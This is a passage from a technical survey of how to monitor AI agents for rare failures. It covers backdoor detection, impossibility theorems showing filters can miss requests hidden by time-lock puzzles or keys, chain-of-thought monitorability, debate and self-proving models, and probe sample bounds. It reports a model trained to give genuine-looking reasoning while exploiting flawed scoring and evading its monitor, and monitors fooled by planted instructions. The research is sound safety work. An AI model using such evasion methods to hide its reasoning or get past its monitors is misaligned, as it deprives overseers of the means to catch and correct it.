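Attribution has its biggest advantage on the software-engineer trigger, which the model has to infer from the text. The model with disguised activations was trained to evade a detector that reads activations, so attribution's perfect score there doesn't show how it would do against a model trained to evade attribution.

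The advantage was smaller on image classifiers. The researchers tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset and scored each defence by how far it reduced the attack's success, minus any loss of normal accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one approaches 1. When 5% of the training data carried the trigger, attribution averaged 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a weakly learned backdoor succeeds less often and so leaves less for a defence to reduce. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem about rare alterations, because the theorem concerns the share of inputs on which the model's answers change, which differs from the share of training data that carries a trigger.

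Another test came closer to a failure without a special trigger. A language model had learned to judge sums in two ways, depending on whether the prompt named Alice, who adds correctly, or Bob, who always raises the first digit of the sum by one. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly. This variant of the method compares all test inputs with each other, so it cannot judge each case as it arrives. The prompt also names the character, which makes the two processes easier to separate than in a failure with no visible sign.

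The researchers' explanation is that a backdoor uses directions in weight space along which changes hardly affect normal answers. They could check this directly in a toy network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes took 208 directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered ones. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1. It was 1.15 in the toy network, and they have not checked it in larger models.

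For a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, the main uncertainty is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 313 normal inputs could still raise them on nearly 1% of all normal inputs, or nearly 100,000 times in 10 million tasks. The method also reacts to harmless novelty. In image tests, it separated ordinary pictures from pictures of an unfamiliar kind.

The trusted set must also be sound. In one image experiment, adding triggered examples until they made up 5% of the set lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931 for simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that averages within each image class. A one-in-a-million trigger is unlikely to contaminate the set that much by chance. A more serious problem is that an example counts as trusted only if the model reached the correct answer by its normal process, and builders often have no way to confirm this.

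Attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on one high-end processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. At that speed, checking all 10 million tasks would take nearly four years. Keenan and colleagues suggest using attribution to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. If the faster monitor flagged 10,000 tasks, checking them would take about 33 hours. However, the combination can only catch failures that the faster monitor flags, and activation-based detectors did worst on the software-engineer trigger, where attribution helped most.

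## Can a monitor catch the failures of a model with more computing power?

A monitor has to check every task, so builders usually give it much less computing power than the model it watches. It then can't repeat the model's computation, and often it can't observe that computation either, because it has only black-box access. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved the main theorems about such monitors in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which they revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

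They study the *filter*, a monitor that blocks whatever it flags. An *input filter* reads a prompt before the watched model receives it, and an *output filter* reads both the prompt and the answer.

### Filters that read only the prompt

The builders of an input filter may query the watched model as often as they like during training. In use, the filter receives only the prompt, and it must let ordinary prompts through so that it can't just block everything. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any varied enough source of ordinary prompts, some model behaves normally on almost all of them but misbehaves on prompts from a second source, which the filter can barely tell apart from the first.

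"Barely" means the filter's recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the cryptography behind the proof gets stronger. If that amount is 0.1 percentage points, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate has a recall of at most 1.1%. The inequality has the same form as the one for total variation distance, but it applies only to filters with limited computing time. The two sources of prompts may still differ greatly, in which case a filter with unlimited time could separate them.

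The theorem has three versions.

| Version | Filters it rules out | Main assumption | Who holds a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Nobody |
| Secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist | The model and the attacker |
| Public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists | Only the model |

A *time-lock puzzle* is a problem that is quick to create but takes a chosen number of steps to solve. The steps must be done one after another, so extra processors do not help. In all three versions, the model can recover the harmful request but the filter cannot. The filter is unable to complete the long computation in the time-lock version, and it lacks the key in the other two.

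The time-lock version of the theorem does not specify how much faster than the model a filter must be for the result to apply. If the model takes on the order of t steps to produce each word or word fragment, the theorem rules out filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If t is 10¹², ignoring constants, the theorem covers filters at least 16 times faster than the model when ε is 0.9, but only those at least a million times faster when ε is 0.5. Ball and colleagues describe Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, as typical of filters that are far smaller than the models they protect. The theorem may or may not apply when the model is 10 or 100 times larger than its filter.

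Because the limit is on sequential steps, it depends on how long the filter may run rather than how much hardware it has. The time-lock version might therefore not apply to a small monitor that can reason for as long as the watched model. The proof also relies on one puzzle from 1996, which a large quantum computer could break. Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof works with newer puzzles that may resist quantum computers.

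Giving a filter more running time does not help against the versions with keys. A filter with as much computing power as the watched model can still fail because it lacks the private key. The public-key version is more worrying for builders, since the attacker needs no secret and the filter may know the public key too. Someone with white-box access could look for the private key in the model's weights, but the search may fail, because Christiano and colleagues' theorem about circuits shows that reading a complete program does not always reveal what is hidden in it.

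Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it, for example by paraphrasing. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter can also fail if it is efficient and its edits belong to a class that some text watermark survives. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical mark in a text. If a mark can survive the edits, so can a hidden request. The theorem doesn't cover filters that may change the prompt's meaning, but users would be unlikely to accept such a filter.

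### Filters that read the answer

Output filters have more information, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that they are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to judge. Their example is a complex plan for cutting a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

In this setup, a function represents harm by giving every answer a number, with zero for a harmless one. The number reflects what eventually happens in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the function when they are running, though both may have seen examples of harmful and harmless answers during training. Computing the function may take far longer than either of them can run.

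For any model and its answers to a prompt, the theorem guarantees that there is a second model, about as fast as the first, and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

The result holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, because setting a puzzle takes far less computation than solving it. A fairly weak model can produce an answer whose consequences take enormous computation to work out. The filter's computing power should therefore be compared with that of the world in which the answer takes effect. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle can be short enough for a patient user to solve, in which case only filters that take less time than that user fail.

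The theorem's weakest point is its measure of harm, which the proof constructs to suit the second model. The theorem shows that there is a measure of harm for which every efficient filter fails, but not that this is true of any harm people worry about.

A monitor mostly doesn't need as much computing power as the model to detect data loss. Builders can run the agent's commands on a copy of the user's files and compare the copy before and after. This finds a deleted file no matter how much computation led to the deletion, although somebody still has to know which files the user wanted. It would miss a script that calculates for a month before deleting files, because the test would end before the deletion. An output filter could refuse every script whose effects it cannot determine in time, but this would cause more false alarms.

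### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

In 2025, Ball and colleagues concluded from these theorems that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that nobody can make a powerful model safe by surrounding it with external filters that decide what is harmful. The 2026 version drops this claim from its title and abstract and discusses it in an appendix. Its abstract also states that the main result on input filters requires a gap in computing power. The revised conclusion is that filtering takes computing resources comparable to the model's own, plus access to the model's internals, and that investment in safety must therefore match or exceed investment in capability.

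The theorems show only that some models cannot be filtered, which is too little to support so general a conclusion about typical models. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make this limit explicit in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. The theorem shows how to turn any honest model into a malicious one by adding a specially built wrapper, but it does not imply that an honestly trained model is already vulnerable. Even in the time-lock version, where users and model share no secret, somebody must have built the model to respond to the hidden requests.

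Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but give two reasons to take it seriously. The first is that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works whatever those internals are. This is a good argument for a regulator dealing with untrusted developers, but a weaker one for a company that trained the model itself and has some idea of what went into it. The second is that in 2016 an attacker stole over 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The theft shows that people exploit odd weaknesses for money, but nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce the weakness in Ball and colleagues' model.

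The step from computing power to investment is also doubtful. No theorem here shows that a filter as powerful as the model would be enough, and the versions with keys show that it sometimes would not be. The theorems also don't show that such a filter is always necessary, since one with little computing power is enough for harm that is easy to recognise. The computing power a filter uses is also different from the amount a company spends on safety.

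*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the theorems to support the claim that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. Großmann concedes that worst-case analysis does not rule out success in restricted settings, but considers it the right standard for general guarantees, which must also cover rare and difficult cases. That standard is fair for guarantees, but not for predicting how well a monitor will do on a particular agent.

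Ball and colleagues also use their results to criticize a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors (2025) for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world through Bayesian inference and have no goals or actions of its own. Bengio and co-authors suggest using it for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. In one arrangement, a Scientist AI proposes experiments and a more powerful one assesses whether they are safe. Ball and colleagues object that, by the theorem on output filters, even the more powerful system may miss some dangerous proposals. They add that if the first system is trustworthy by design, it is unclear why it needs a second one to check it.

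Ball and colleagues also object that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail cannot reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful agent. Bengio and co-authors accept that a guardrail must match the intelligence of the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

That question has reasonable answers. A system that only predicts could be as capable as the agent but would not take actions, which is the agent's job. Checking a proposal can also take much less computation than finding one. And a second check on a trustworthy design makes sense if its builders are not certain that the design worked. The theorems show that a Scientist AI could not be guaranteed to catch every failure of every possible agent, but they don't show how well it would do with agents that people actually train.

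Ball and colleagues also conclude that agency is needed, because sometimes the only way to judge an action is to carry it out in the world. This follows only for harm that no practical simulation reveals. A monitor can run commands on a copy of the files, for example, without having goals of its own.

### What written reasoning adds

In the theorems above, the monitor gets only an answer from the watched model. Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can read this *chain of thought* too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when reading the chain of thought helps. They assume that the model reads a prompt, writes its reasoning and then produces an output, and that the prompt and output alone determine whether the case is a failure.

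Their analysis uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2·I),

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the failure, once the monitor knows the prompt. If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information (nats) about the failure, it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

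The gain is positive only if the reasoning also carries information about the output beyond what the prompt gives, because the failure depends on the reasoning only through the output. If an agent wrote the same plan for every task of a given kind, regardless of what it then did, its reasoning would not help any monitor.

However, information about the output is not sufficient. Suppose the agent's reasoning determines the name of the backup folder but is unrelated to whether files survive. The reasoning then predicts part of the output very well but doesn't help predict the failure. Anwar and colleagues express the information that the reasoning carries about the output as the sum of the information it carries about the failure and the information it carries about the rest of the output.

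This partly explains an earlier finding that monitors do better on tasks a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. On such tasks the reasoning must carry information about the output, so the necessary condition holds. But the condition also holds when the model writes a justification for an answer it has already reached, and that justification may mislead the monitor.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare failures because reading the model's reasoning can be very useful without improving accuracy at all. If a suspicious remark in the reasoning raises the probability of data loss from one in a million to 10%, the best guess is still "no failure", but any reviewer would want to see the task. The argument about independence also holds for recall, since reasoning that carries no information about the output beyond the prompt cannot improve recall at any false-alarm rate.

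A real monitor falls short of the best possible one for two reasons. It may misread the reasoning and so predict the wrong output, an error that Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. It may also misjudge whether a given output counts as a failure, which they call *elicitation error*. They measure each by how far the monitor's probabilities diverge from the true ones, and prove that

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

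If each error is 0.005, the loss is at most 14 percentage points. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the agent's failure rate, the two errors would have to add up to no more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing can't confirm errors that small, so for rare failures the formula is more useful for diagnosis than as a guarantee.

A monitor with a large information gap needs training on the watched model's own reasoning and outputs, while one with a large elicitation error needs more capacity, more time to think, or clearer instructions about what counts as a failure. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate at present, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. They cite monitors that accepted misleading excuses and others that followed instructions planted in the text they were reading.

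If a model does learn to reason in a private code, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using the watched model as its own monitor removes this gap, because a copy predicts the outputs exactly as the original would. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why, in one experiment, a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor. But such a monitor takes as much compute to run as the watched model, and it may also make the same errors of judgment.

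Training the watched model can change the information in its reasoning. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems with flawed scoring that accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the output reduced this behaviour.

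That reward needs no labelled failures, which helps considerably when failures are rare. It does not guarantee better monitoring of any particular failure, because a model could earn it by revealing more about harmless parts of its output. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Checking an argument instead of finding it

A weak monitor can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found, if stronger models supply the right evidence. Suppose the agent has moved a million files and reports that they still total 3 trillion bytes. The monitor, here called the *judge*, can look up the size of only one file. A second model has added up all the sizes and reports a different total.

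The judge asks the agent for the total size of each half of the files and checks that the two figures add up to 3 trillion. If the claimed total is false, at least one of these figures is false too, and the second model's task is to pick a false one. The agent then splits the chosen half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds a single file remains, and the judge looks up its size. If the agent's total was wrong and the second model always picked a false figure, the agent's figure for this last file is also false. If the total was right, an honest agent's figures are correct in every round, whatever the second model picks. The judge does 20 additions and one look-up instead of a million look-ups.

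*Debate* applies this idea to AI oversight by having two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In earlier theory, the honest debater might need exponentially more computing than the original problem takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents "doubly efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater needs little more computing than the problem takes and the judge needs much less.

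For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T·log T. The judge's work depends on the computation's memory use and only logarithmically on its length. If some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a user would want to keep a file, the judge needs to consult a person only a fixed number of times, however long the computation. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has exponentially more computing power.

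The guarantee also covers human answers that vary at random, provided the result is not too sensitive to them. If the probability of every answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most K·δ, for some constant K. The number of human judgments then grows as K² and not with T. With K = 10, debate needs on the order of 100 judgments. If the conclusion fails whenever any one of 10,000 judgments is wrong, K is 10,000 and debate needs on the order of 100 million, so it does not reduce the number of human judgments.

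Debate reduces the judge's work but not the total work. The second model had to add up all million file sizes, so someone still has to run a model about as strong as the agent. That model must also try to win. If the two debaters cooperate against the judge, or both overlook the same missing file, the judge never learns of the error. The guarantee also assumes that the problem has a step-by-step solution a person could check in principle, and that the person judges each step correctly. Much expert work is hard to break into such steps.

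A dishonest debater can also exploit arguments too large for either side to check. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is doubtful but cannot point to the error, so it loses. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the problem with a debate between two models. One model, the *prover*, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover can then dispute an estimate, which moves the debate to that claim. This repeats until the debate reaches a question that a person can judge.

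The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example, it can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If the conclusion needs every claim and their errors are independent, the probability that the conclusion holds is only about 37%. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it cannot do if it doesn't know where the error is either. The paper proves that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

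The main assumption is *stability*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. If an honest prover's conclusion depends on 100 separate claims, a 1% doubt about each is hard to refute, and together these doubts undermine the conclusion. The prover needs an argument that tolerates such doubts, for instance one with several independent lines of support. Nobody knows how many true conclusions about an AI agent's behaviour have such arguments. Both papers on debate are theoretical, so they don't show that training would produce good debaters.

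For some problems, the watched model can convince the judge without an opponent. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) describes how to train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking procedure, the *verifier*. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier may send the model questions, some chosen at random.

The experiments used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 462 and 1,071, the answer is 21. The model proves this by supplying the numbers 7 and −3, because 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The verifier only has to do this calculation and check that 21 divides both numbers. With the best training method, a small language model gave a correct answer and proved it in about 96% of cases.

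The verifier's protection against wrong answers holds for every input and every model, however powerful. If a wrong answer can pass one round of questions with a probability of at most one half, it passes 20 independent rounds with a probability of less than one in a million. But the model's success rate in proving correct answers is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, and it may drop when the inputs change.

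This protection works however rare the failures are, because the verifier needs no examples of failures and tests each answer separately. The theorems about filters don't apply to a verifier that rejects everything without a proof, because they assume that the filter must accept ordinary prompts or answers that lack proofs. But the verifier raises a false alarm whenever an answer is correct and the agent can't prove it. If an agent could prove only 96% of its correct results, the verifier would reject about 400,000 of its 10 million tasks.

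A verifier also needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a fast way to check a proof that an answer meets it. An agent can prove that every file on a given list still exists unchanged, for example by letting the verifier compare short fingerprints of the files. But it cannot prove in the same way that the list includes everything its user wanted to keep.

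## Does a large pretrained monitor need fewer examples?

Judging whether an agent deleted something its user wanted to keep takes general knowledge about people and their files. Large language models acquire much of that knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. A monitor built on such a model, whether as a probe or through a prompt, needs a handful of failures only to identify which of the many distinctions inside the model is the relevant one, rather than to learn what an unwanted deletion is.

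Bounds based on VC dimension treat every rule in a class alike, so they cannot reflect the advantage of pretraining. Other bounds can reflect it, but they depend on conditions that are hard for builders to check.

### Ranking the rules before seeing any failures

To use the *Occam bound*, named after Occam's razor, the builders must give every rule a positive *prior weight* before they look at the failures, and the weights must add up to at most 1. They then pick the rule with the largest weight among those that classify every example correctly.

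Suppose the true rule has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 2²⁰ rules (about a million) can have a weight that large, and those are the only ones the builders could pick by mistake. A rule that misses more than 10% of failures flags all k failure examples with a probability below 0.9 to the power k. The chance that any of the million does so is therefore below 2²⁰ × 0.9ᵏ, which falls to 5% at about k = 160. The usual formula is slightly more cautious:

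failures needed = (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where w is the prior weight of the true rule, 1 − δ is the confidence and m is the permitted miss rate. For 90% recall with 95% confidence, it gives (13.9 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 170 failures.

A weight of 2⁻²⁰ suits a rule that takes 20 bits to specify. One such rule uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as deleting a backup. With a million features, the rule "alarm when feature 734,112 is active" takes 20 bits. The table gives the number of failures for this and other rules, and how many random tasks would contain that many failures at a rate of one per million.

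| Rule | Prior weight | Failures needed | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equally plausible rules | 1/20 | 60 | 60 million |
| One feature out of a million | 2⁻²⁰ | 170 | 170 million |
| Two such features together | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 310 | 310 million |
| One particular phrase of eight words | 10⁻³² | 770 | 770 million |

In this formula, ln(1/w) replaces the VC dimension. A class with d = 100 required about 1,000 failures for the same recall, so a good ranking can reduce the number of failures needed about sixfold. The ranking doesn't change the factor 1/p in the last column, because pretraining the monitor doesn't make the agent fail more often. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the 10 failures in the agent's record guarantee a recall of only 19%.

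Builders can avoid the factor 1/p by staging failures or collecting them from a weaker version of the agent. Staging 170 failures is feasible, whereas labelling 170 million tasks may not be. The bound then applies to failures like the staged ones, which may differ from the failures that occur in use.

The monitor also has to fit the normal examples. Otherwise the builders could pick the rule "always alarm", which is very simple and catches every failure. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 10 million normal tasks, the same calculation limits its false-alarm rate to about 1.7 in a million, or 17 false alarms in the next 10 million tasks. That is about twice the number of true alarms, so with a good ranking, an ordinary log can supply enough normal examples.

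A poor ranking weakens the bound but never makes it false. If the true rule isn't on the list, the guarantee still holds for any listed rule that fits all the examples, with that rule's weight in the formula. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The table gives 770 examples for the eight-word phrase, though two or three failing transcripts would usually reveal it. Pretraining doesn't help with such a phrase, because general knowledge gives no reason to rank one arbitrary string of words above another.

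### Learning on top of a shared representation

The Occam bound takes the ranking as given. A second line of theory asks when earlier training produces a useful starting point. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study a learner that works in two stages. It first learns a *representation*, a way of turning raw inputs into a list of features, from t earlier tasks with n labelled examples each. It then keeps the representation fixed and learns a simple rule on top of it from s examples of a new task. A probe on a pretrained model follows the same plan. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most an amount on the order of

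(1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)) + √(C(F)/s).

C(H) measures the complexity of the class of representations, and C(F) measures the complexity of the simple rules. The number ν measures how well the earlier tasks cover what the new task needs.

Only the second term depends on the new examples, and it doesn't contain C(H). Suppose the representation has a complexity of 10 billion and the probe has a complexity of 100. With plentiful earlier data, the number of new examples needed scales with the probe's complexity of 100. A learner starting from scratch could need a number that scales with 10 billion.

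Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, found a faster rate for predicting a number with squared error. For linear representations that reduce D inputs to q features, their bound is on the order of D·q/(n·t) + q/s, compared with D/s for learning the new task alone. With D = 10,000 inputs, q = 20 features, and t = 1,000 earlier tasks of n = 10,000 examples each, the first term is 0.02. With s = 1,000 examples of the new task, the second term is also 0.02. Learning the new task alone would take 250,000 examples to reach the same total of 0.04.

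The result of Du and colleagues depends on the coverage condition, which requires the earlier tasks to put weight on every direction in the space of features. A representation with limited capacity can then do well on all of those tasks only if it preserves every direction. Without this condition, the representation may lose information that the monitor needs. Suppose the useful features are how many files the agent deletes and whether the user still needs them. If every earlier task depends only on the number of files, a representation that discards whether the user needs them does just as well on all of those tasks. No number of data-loss examples will then produce a good probe, because the representation no longer contains that information.

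When coverage is poor but not zero, compensating for it takes far more earlier data. If ν falls by a factor of 1,000, the first term in the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues grows by the same factor, and offsetting that takes a million times as much earlier data. More failure examples don't help with this, since they reduce only the second term.

Choosing the earlier tasks at random does not guarantee coverage. Maurer and co-authors analysed random task selection in 2016, and their bound contains a term that shrinks with the number of tasks t, as 1/√t, however many examples each task has. An example shows that this term is unavoidable in general, because an important direction may be missing from all the tasks when there are few of them.

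For a monitor, the condition concerns the direction in which failures differ from normal cases. Pretraining text probably covers ordinary data loss well, because it contains many accounts of people losing files. It may not cover a peculiarity that an agent acquires in later training, such as an internal state that precedes failure and corresponds to no human concept. A probe on the agent's own activations has an advantage over a separate monitor in this case, because if the agent's behaviour depends on that state, its activations must contain some trace of it, though a simple probe may not be able to read it.

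Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that every task has the same distribution of inputs, but a training set in which half the cases are failures is very different from general text. Du and colleagues allow the distributions to differ as long as the earlier inputs vary at least c times as much in every direction as the new ones do. Their bound on the risk grows in proportion to 1/c, so it is weak for inputs that barely occur in pretraining. Both theorems are about tasks with labelled examples, so applying them to a language model requires treating next-word prediction as a large collection of such tasks, and nobody knows how to measure ν for that collection.

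### How a probe with thousands of inputs can learn from few examples

A linear probe with 4,000 inputs has a VC dimension of 4,001. By the estimate d/m, it would need about 40,000 failures for 90% recall, yet such probes often do well with far fewer. *Margin bounds* explain how this is possible by replacing the number of inputs with a measure of how far apart the two classes lie.

The *perceptron*, one of the oldest learning methods, shows why. It starts with all weights at zero. Whenever it misclassifies a case, it adds the case's readings to the weights if the case was a failure and subtracts them if it was normal. Suppose that each case's readings form a vector of length at most R, and that some boundary separates the failures from the normal cases, with every case at least γ from it.

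1. Each correction moves the weights by at least γ in the direction that separates the classes. After M corrections they have moved at least M·γ in that direction.
2. The perceptron corrects only cases that the current weights get wrong, so a correction never points the same way as the weights. Their length after M corrections is therefore at most R·√M.
3. The movement in one direction cannot exceed the total length, so M·γ ≤ R·√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

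The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on how long the perceptron runs. If γ is a fifth of R, the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes. On a billion labelled tasks with 1,000 failures, it would miss at most 2.5% of the failures and raise at most 25 false alarms. On the agent's record of 10 million tasks, the bound guarantees much less, since the 25 mistakes could include all 10 failures.

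A balanced sample uses the failures more efficiently. If the builders keep the weights from a randomly chosen point in a run over n random examples, the expected error is at most 25/n. With 250 failures and 250 normal cases, this bound is 5%, so the expected miss rate is at most 10%.

Pretraining helps if it makes the margin wide. If γ is only one hundredth of R, the limit rises from 25 mistakes to 10,000. Du and colleagues prove something similar for representations with many features but limited size. In their bound, the number of new examples depends on how much the readings vary in the most variable direction. The total variation over all directions affects only the earlier training. With 4,000 equally variable readings, that total is 4,000 times the variation in any one direction.

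A clean margin is a strong assumption for a monitor, because it has to hold for every normal task. If one normal task in 10,000 lies on the wrong side of the boundary, the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms in 10 million tasks, even if the two classes look perfectly separate in a sample of a few hundred. Versions of the bound that allow exceptions add a term for them, and when one task in a million fails, that term soon exceeds the failure rate.

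### Monitors with an instruction and no examples

A prompted monitor receives no failure examples. Its builders describe the failure in words, for instance "flag any task in which the agent deleted files that the user still needed", and the model applies the description to each transcript. In terms of the Occam bound, the instruction changes the ranking of the possible rules, and a good instruction puts most of the weight on one of them. If the true rule has more than half the weight, no other rule can outrank it, and the monitor needs no failure examples.

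A hundred-word instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry about 1,300 bits, far more than the 20 needed to pick one rule out of a million. Whether the instruction works depends on whether the model already represents the rule and whether the instruction gets the model to use it. The builders must also know what to describe. They can describe data loss without knowing its cause, but not a trigger that nobody has discovered.

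The closest theory concerns prompts that contain worked examples, which a model can learn from without changing its weights. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) treats a trained model as a learning algorithm run on the examples in the prompt, and bounds its error on a new task. The bound again requires the new task to resemble a diverse set of training tasks. Many examples of only a few tasks don't help much, and the model may fail on prompts longer than those it trained on. In the paper's experiments, a fairly small number of training tasks was enough, and results were better on new tasks closer to them.

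No theorem yet guarantees that a model applies the rule its instruction describes rather than a similar one. For example, a model might flag deletions that users complain about and overlook deletions that nobody has noticed. No theorem limits a prompted monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate from its instruction either, so builders have to measure both. If they write 20 instructions and keep one that catches every failure in a random sample, the first row of the table applies, and a sample with about 60 failures is enough to guarantee 90% recall with 95% confidence.

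### Probes trained on one to ten failures

Experiments can show how much pretraining helps in practice. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on very few failures and many normal cases. In one task, probes on Gemma 2 9B were trained to detect spam emails, which stood in for failures, with 1,750 ordinary emails as normal cases. In the other, probes on Llama 3.3 70B were trained to detect dishonest answers, with 340 normal cases. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

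They compared this with balanced training, which uses only as many normal cases as failures. The table shows the average gain from the additional normal cases for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task | Failures in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
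| Dishonesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

This fits the earlier finding that extra normal cases soon stop adding much. When a probe compares the averages of the two classes, an unlimited supply of normal cases helps only as much as doubling both samples. The reported gains may also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since builders with only a few examples of failure couldn't tell in advance which five designs would score highest.

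Probes on larger models generally needed fewer failures, though the trend was not perfectly regular. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam test on Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, and found that size helped most clearly with 1 to 10 failures. This result is consistent with the idea that larger models represent familiar concepts more cleanly, but the experiment didn't measure margins or coverage directly.

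They also asked a language model to write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of failures this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 points for the five best designs, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made the average probe worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The researchers suspect that these probes learned the style of the generated emails, and found that some of these emails were nearly identical. Probes based on sparse autoencoder features, however, continued to improve.

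Synthetic examples do not count as independent failures in any of the bounds. If a model writes 19 variations on one real case, all 20 examples may share features unrelated to the failure, and a rule that detects those features fits the training data perfectly.

The number of examples a probe needs also varies greatly between concepts. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes for several concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Cutting the training set from 590 synthetic examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes situations or harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect whether the assistant followed its user's instruction. With 80 real examples, the AUROC for harmful replies was 0.02 below its value at the largest available sample, and the AUROC for instruction-following was 0.18 below.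 Detecting the loss of files that a user wanted to keep is more like detecting instruction-following, because it depends on how an action relates to a request.

### Familiar concepts and frequent failures

The spam and honesty tests provide little evidence about failures that a model doesn't already recognise. Before the spam test, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked Gemma whether each email was spam and discarded those it got wrong, because they wanted to test whether probes can read out information the model already has. A few examples were enough to locate a distinction that Gemma could already make, which is the easiest case in the Occam bound. The researchers describe spam as a relatively simple concept and warn that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

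Their test sets contained equal numbers of failures and normal cases. This doesn't distort AUROC, or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, but it hides how few alarms would be true in ordinary use. A useful monitor for the agent needs a false-alarm rate about 10,000 times lower than the 1% in these tests, and 1,750 normal cases are too few to set a probe's threshold that strictly. Even if none of them triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%.

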